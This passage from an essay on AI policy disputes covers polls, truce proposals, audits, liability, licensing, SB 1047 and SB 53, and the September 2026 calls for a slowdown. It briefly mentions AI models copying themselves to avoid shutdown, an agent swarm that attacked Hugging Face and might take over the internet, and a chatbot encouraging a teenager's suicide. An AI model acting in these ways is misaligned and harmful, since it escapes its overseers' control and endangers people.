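Repeated polls also offer a hint about the effects of long exposure to these warnings, which Hoes and Gilardi could not test. Warnings of extinction grew much louder between August 2025 and October 2026, but the share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind stayed at about 62%. Meanwhile, opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites Associated Press figures showing that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. A boom in data centers and a war in which the American military used AI are more likely causes of these increases than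 warnings of extinction, but the warnings did not prevent present harms from gaining attention.

### What happens when people see experts disagree?

The dispute between the camps might itself do harm if people who see experts disagree stop listening to any of them. Americans do want to hear from scientists. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they said policy debates about AI should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values.

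Research on other sciences gives some reason for concern. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that admitting a margin of error usually did not harm trust and sometimes helped, whereas telling people that experts disagreed tended to reduce it. This matters for AI because a journalist can often describe the same facts either way. For example, a journalist could introduce the same survey with "nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is" or "experts are at war over catastrophe".

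*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a set of experiments on scientific disputes, found that a dissenting source could substantially change people's trust in a scientist and belief in the scientist's claim. But participants paid surprisingly little attention to signs that a source had a conflict of interest. If the same is true of AI, readers may give an executive who dismisses a danger nearly as much weight as an independent researcher who warns of it.

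Displays of expert agreement may achieve less than their organizers hope. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of attitudes to vaccination, found that people who believed scientists agreed were much more likely to support vaccination. Researchers told some participants that 97% of medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe, well above the participants' average estimate of about 74%, but found no evidence that this changed support. People may believe that experts agree because they already like the policy. On this evidence, the list of experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction would persuade few people who were not already worried.

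Visible disagreement might have equally little effect on what people want from governments. The experts Americans saw in the news in September 2026 disagreed about nearly everything, yet 91% of the people Quinnipiac polled at the end of that month said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

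## Do the camps want the same policies?

Some people think the camps have no real dispute, because they recommend the same policies. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Journalists were then contrasting celebrities who feared AI with researchers who did not. Alexander listed a dozen eminent researchers who took the danger seriously. In his account, both "believers" and "skeptics" thought that a few bright people should start working on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers put more emphasis on starting the work, and the skeptics on avoiding panic and bans.

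Some well-known skeptics held this view. Yann LeCun said that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought that even a small chance justified some effort. Alexander concluded that the two sides differed mainly over when to start preparing, which depended on whether AI might one day improve too suddenly for anyone to catch up.

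But they had agreed on measures that required little sacrifice. Paying a few researchers cost almost nothing, and it was easy to oppose a ban when nobody had built anything that seemed worth banning. In 2015 LeCun cited Yoshua Bengio for the view that there was plenty of time. Ten years later Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, while LeCun still opposed restrictions on research. Finding out whether the camps want the same policies requires looking at measures that would make someone give something up.

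### Proposals for a truce

Several academics have tried to turn this kind of agreement into a plan. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they regroup around a different question, whether to develop AI for its intellectual interest or for its effects on society. People who care about the effects could work together on persuading more researchers to care, on technical research that helps with any AI system, and on policies that last. Baum's example of the technical research is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper about the cleaning robot, which people on both sides had praised.

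Baum's plan is less even-handed than it looks. It starts with present harms because it is easier to interest people in them, and Baum expects some of the new recruits to come to care about future generations. An ethicist might reasonably see this as recruitment for the other camp. Baum also cites a suggestion that laws could stay relevant by using general wording, such as an instruction to choose the design that benefits society more. However, people would keep disagreeing about what such a law meant.

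In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh appealed to each side's interests. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies because those policies may shape what comes later, and that people worried about the present could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. Prunkl and Whittlestone were more interested in improving the vocabulary than in building a coalition. They plotted research groups by how advanced the AI they studied was and how far ahead they looked. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, usually considered a "long-term" group, looked far ahead but studied everything from current systems to very advanced ones.

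Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the camps make "incompletely theorized agreements". In these agreements, a term from constitutional law, people settle on a practical measure and set aside their reasons for it. Stix and Maas recommend this when a problem is urgent and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon. The best-known precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that a participant in the discussions beforehand said they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

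Stix and Maas give rules for military AI as one example. One campaigner may want them because today's systems could mistake a civilian for a soldier, and another because she fears an arms race in ever more powerful machines. Both can support the same treaty. Stix and Maas argue that scientists get more from governments when they present a united front, as scientists did before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. They contrast this with nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity made the difference, but a legislator could plausibly ignore experts who spend a hearing attacking each other.

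Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can collapse suddenly when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. A hasty agreement on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible development", which hides the disagreement and leads to no action.

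Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggested that AI researchers manage short- and long-term risks together, as companies already do with unrelated dangers. A chemical manufacturer, for example, plans both for spills next week and for climate policy that could eventually make its business unviable. Its managers place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and potential damage, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. On Sætra and Danaher's tentative grid, human extinction is unlikely but has an enormous impact, while discrimination is extremely likely and has a smaller one.

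The grid would help people who are talking past each other. Someone could accept that extinction belongs on it and still propose to tolerate the risk for now. But the safety camp's main claim is that extinction is not especially unlikely, so the two sides would soon argue about where to put it. Sætra and Danaher also concede that some ethicists would refuse to fill in the grid, because they consider choosing which risks to measure a political act.

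### Measures that inform outsiders

The camps agree most closely about measures that let outsiders find out what AI companies are doing, such as audits of AI systems by independent experts. In "Who Audits the Auditors?" (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recommended that the law require such audits and that companies disclose the main findings. The Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory third-party audits in April 2023, a few weeks after its pause letter. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as "normal technology", endorsed outside audits in their joint article with the AI Futures Project.

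All of them want an auditor who can contradict the company, but they would have that auditor look for different things. An ethicist's auditor might check whether a hiring program rejects more women than equally qualified men. A safety researcher's auditor might check whether a model can copy itself to another computer and avoid shutdown. A system could easily pass one test and fail the other. The camps may also disagree about who the auditors should be. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted the people most likely to be harmed to take part. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered in 2026 to bring "embedded evaluators" into the company's offices. According to IBTimes' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, they would have desks, badges, laptops and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They would see much more of the company than an outsider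 could, but they may find it harder to embarrass people they share an office with.

The camps also agree on incident reporting but again differ over which incidents count. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, known as SB 53, requires developers to report incidents such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A wrongful arrest caused by face recognition software would not qualify. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted a standard way to report harms of that kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, regardless of how AI develops. One reporting system can cover both kinds of incident at little extra cost, so the camps don't need to compete here.

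Both camps have asked for nearly the same legal protection for whistleblowers, because both have members who lost or gave up jobs after criticizing their employers. Timnit Gebru was asking about legal protection for AI ethics researchers before she left Google. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed. The letter mentioned entrenched inequality and misinformation as well as extinction. But the legislature passed SB 53 with protections only for employees who work on catastrophic risks, the safety camp's concern. The law would not protect an employee in Gebru's position, with a complaint about bias and energy use.

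### Liability

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by one could sue as they can over other products, according to The New York Times. The idea appeals to ethicists, who have long wanted companies to be held responsible for what they sell. The Future of Life Institute also called for liability in 2023.

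Lawsuits work better for some harms than for others. A lawsuit can compensate the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to attempt suicide. It does less for a job applicant who never learns that a program rejected her because of her race, which is one reason ethicists also ask for disclosure. And after a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody would be left to sue. To address this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk of the larger disaster as well as for the damage it did. Courts would have to estimate that risk, which the camps disagree about.

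Accelerationists generally oppose new liability rules, but some accept that lawsuits affect companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a critic of AI regulation, told AI executives in September 2026 that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He argued that this gave them a selfish reason to be careful, so there was reason to doubt that they were acting out of altruism.

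### Measures that decide who may build

The camps divide more sharply over rules about who may have powerful AI. When a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Safety researchers worry because users can train away the safeguards and the company can never take the model back. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open releases because they expect society to be more resilient when many people can study AI and use it for defense. Most accelerationists also favor open releases.

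Ethicists are divided over openness. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues showed that a large collection of training images contained pornography and racist stereotypes, which they could do because the collection was open to inspection. But people have used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. In a 2023 paper, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that openness does little to spread power as long as a few companies own the computers and data needed to build large models.

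People who worry about concentrated power can support different policies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that the real danger is a few companies controlling AI, and that broad access protects against it, though he has also signaled that Meta may keep its most powerful future models to itself. LeCun, who used to work for him, calls "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger, according to the Washington State broadcaster TVW. Gebru has warned about concentrated power for years but would be unlikely to accept Meta as the solution.

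Licensing, or something similar, has supporters in more than one camp. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before building or releasing a powerful model. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested this to the Senate in May 2023. Many safety researchers like the idea because it applies before any harm occurs, and they doubt that legislators could react in time afterwards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates how slow political institutions are by comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute and two other organizations, which are close to the ethics camp, proposed that companies should have to prove their systems harmless at every stage, from development to use.

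That June, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They later argued that if the law allows only a few companies to have powerful AI, each becomes a single point of failure, where one leak or abuse could do enormous damage. Accelerationists add that established companies would use licenses to keep out competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, therefore side with accelerationists against licensing, which parts of the ethics and safety camps support. Their objection depends on a factual belief that many defenders will be able to handle AI's dangers. If they came to expect a single system that could overpower all the defenders, they would have good reason to reconsider.

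People who share a fear of AI catastrophe still disagree about whether to pause or ban development. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TVW that the institute expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wants an indefinite pause. Anthropic has the same fear but favors a different policy. In June 2026 it wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown, according to Quartz (2026), but argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

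Ethicists who oppose building AGI might support a ban on superintelligence, though they would not want the law to imply that it is imminent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a meaningful concept, so in their view a ban would restrict real research to prevent something they cannot define.

### The split over SB 1047

In 2024, researchers fought publicly over California's Senate Bill 1047, which combined several of these measures. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and whose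 model then caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun, Andrew Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it. After some amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

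Opponents concentrated on liability and open weights. Li argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they might be held responsible for what others did with them, and that universities, which depend on such models, would suffer. Supporters replied that the bill exempted any model a university could afford to train, and that the duty to shut a model down ended once it left the developer's control. These replies answered the complaint about shutdown, but not the worry that large companies would become more cautious about releasing models openly. Li also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. This resembled the ethics camp's complaint about talk of extinction, but Li used it to oppose a regulation.

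However, Encode Justice, one of the sponsors of the safety camp's most important bill, began with the ethics camp's concern about algorithmic discrimination. Sneha Revanur founded the youth group in 2020 to fight the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system. Those algorithms are the same kind of software as COMPAS, the program ProPublica had examined.

Each side also questioned the other's motives. Supporters pointed out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, had funded Li's new company. Opponents pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was linked to another sponsor, had co-founded a company that might sell safety tests. Hendrycks gave up his stake. These financial ties were real, but they do not explain the views of people like Bengio, who had no obvious commercial interest in the bill.

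The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used for high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument that spring. They said that safety is not a property of a model, since a model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is running a business or a scam. Newsom also signed a law that month requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had asked for in 2023.

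A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection from SB 1047, most of which provide information. It dropped the compulsory audits and the liability for critical harm, which would have cost developers the most. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

### September 2026

Many people at AI companies wanted to slow down before the subject became major news. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

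Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he thought many people at OpenAI didn't understand the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to race in case someone less careful got there first. He wanted the American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

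Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to say this, leaving two months before any of them would have vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. A whistleblower law would have done little for him, because he objected to a race that the companies were running openly. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed, and announced that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

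On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said* lists the three steps he proposed: stronger testing with independent evaluators, coordination among the leading companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic would take the first step whatever its rivals did.

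Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Altman promised OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators and said it would not go public before 2027. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which didn't commit him to any action. His support is also hard to interpret because Anthropic was paying him to use his data centers.

On Sunday, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and blamed unspecified "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. On Monday, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Later that month, however, he agreed on voluntary safety principles with six companies.

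Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, but to stop pretending that they needed permission, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). This is a fair reply to anyone who waits for a law before letting in evaluators, but it doesn't solve the coordination problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that does not. Altman had asked for the government's help mainly with coordination between countries, so he and Sacks disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

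Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared that month at the same conference in Washington, the Pro-Human Assembly. Both demanded restrictions on AI development, government oversight and accountability for companies. Their plans, as Texas Public Radio describes them, were quite different, and neither matched Amodei's:

| | Pace of AI development | Who should act | Other countries |
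|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower, without a full stop | Companies and governments | International cooperation |
| Sanders | An immediate pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | The federal government, with rules set by scientists | A treaty with China |
| Bannon | Slower | A national regulator | Cut China off from American AI technology |
| Johnson | No moratorium | Companies | Stay ahead of China |

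A country can pursue both a treaty and a technology embargo, as the United States did when it signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it. But Sanders wanted to end the race with China, while Bannon wanted to keep China from competing.

AI ethicists set out their terms for this kind of proposal in 2023, when the "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors answered the pause letter. By those terms, Amodei's offer of outside evaluators would provide some accountability, but none of his three steps gives workers or the targets of surveillance any say. Narayanan and Kapoor had already supported independent audits, so they could easily accept his first step. An agreement on pace among the few leading companies is hard to reconcile with their view that people are safer when many organizations have access to AI. By November, skeptics were calling the new warnings a distraction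 too, and saying they could lead to rules that favor the largest companies.

### What a coalition can hide

Some people in the safety camp have argued that both camps should unite against the AI companies. In their view, a few unaccountable companies are deciding how much risk everyone else must bear, whether AI is a crude text predictor or nearly superintelligent. They think the camps can fight that power together and leave their scientific disagreements for later.

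In September 2026, the people calling most prominently for a slowdown included the heads of the AI companies. A coalition that wants development to slow down soon has good reason to welcome Amodei and Altman, who can slow it down themselves. But if the coalition wants to reduce their power, it has good reason to keep them out, especially since an agreement among the leading companies might protect their lead. Sanders, for example, has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the leading AI firms to finance a public fund. People can work for both aims, but they will have to choose between them when a bargain with the companies serves one and damages the other.

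Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots," has rejected the alliance for a related reason. Sætra and Danaher quote her view that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, because they are powerful latecomers who ignored years of work by AI's critics. If a law requires companies to publish audit results, it makes little difference why each legislator voted for it. Her distrust matters more for a licensing agency, because its staff will keep making new decisions. An ethicist who helped create the agency could find it full of people who consider discrimination a minor problem.

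A coalition for a slowdown also leaves open what happens when the slowdown ends. Amodei wrote in his essay that failing to build the technology "deprives humanity of benefits". If researchers solved alignment, he would presumably want to speed up again. Gebru would still object to a few companies building a machine meant to do everything, and supporters of a permanent ban, such as Sanders, would object too. Their agreement would break down once the slowdown had achieved its purpose, which is the kind of brittleness Stix and Maas warned about.

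Even people who support the same safeguards may want to protect different things. Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" inspired the scaling camp, was on Slate Star Codex's 2015 list of researchers who took the risks of AI seriously. He had called for legal and political arrangements to make sure human-level AI worked out well, as almost anyone in the safety camp would. But he also expected that we would not control such AIs and that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important.

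The camps can still work together despite these conflicts, but they have reason to keep their coalitions narrow. An ethicist and a safety researcher who jointly campaign for incident reporting give up very little, because neither has to pretend to agree with the other about extinction. They would give up more by campaigning together for a pause without saying what would end it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* named scientific consensus on safety and strong public support as its conditions, so someone who opposes superintelligence in all circumstances could at least see what she was signing.
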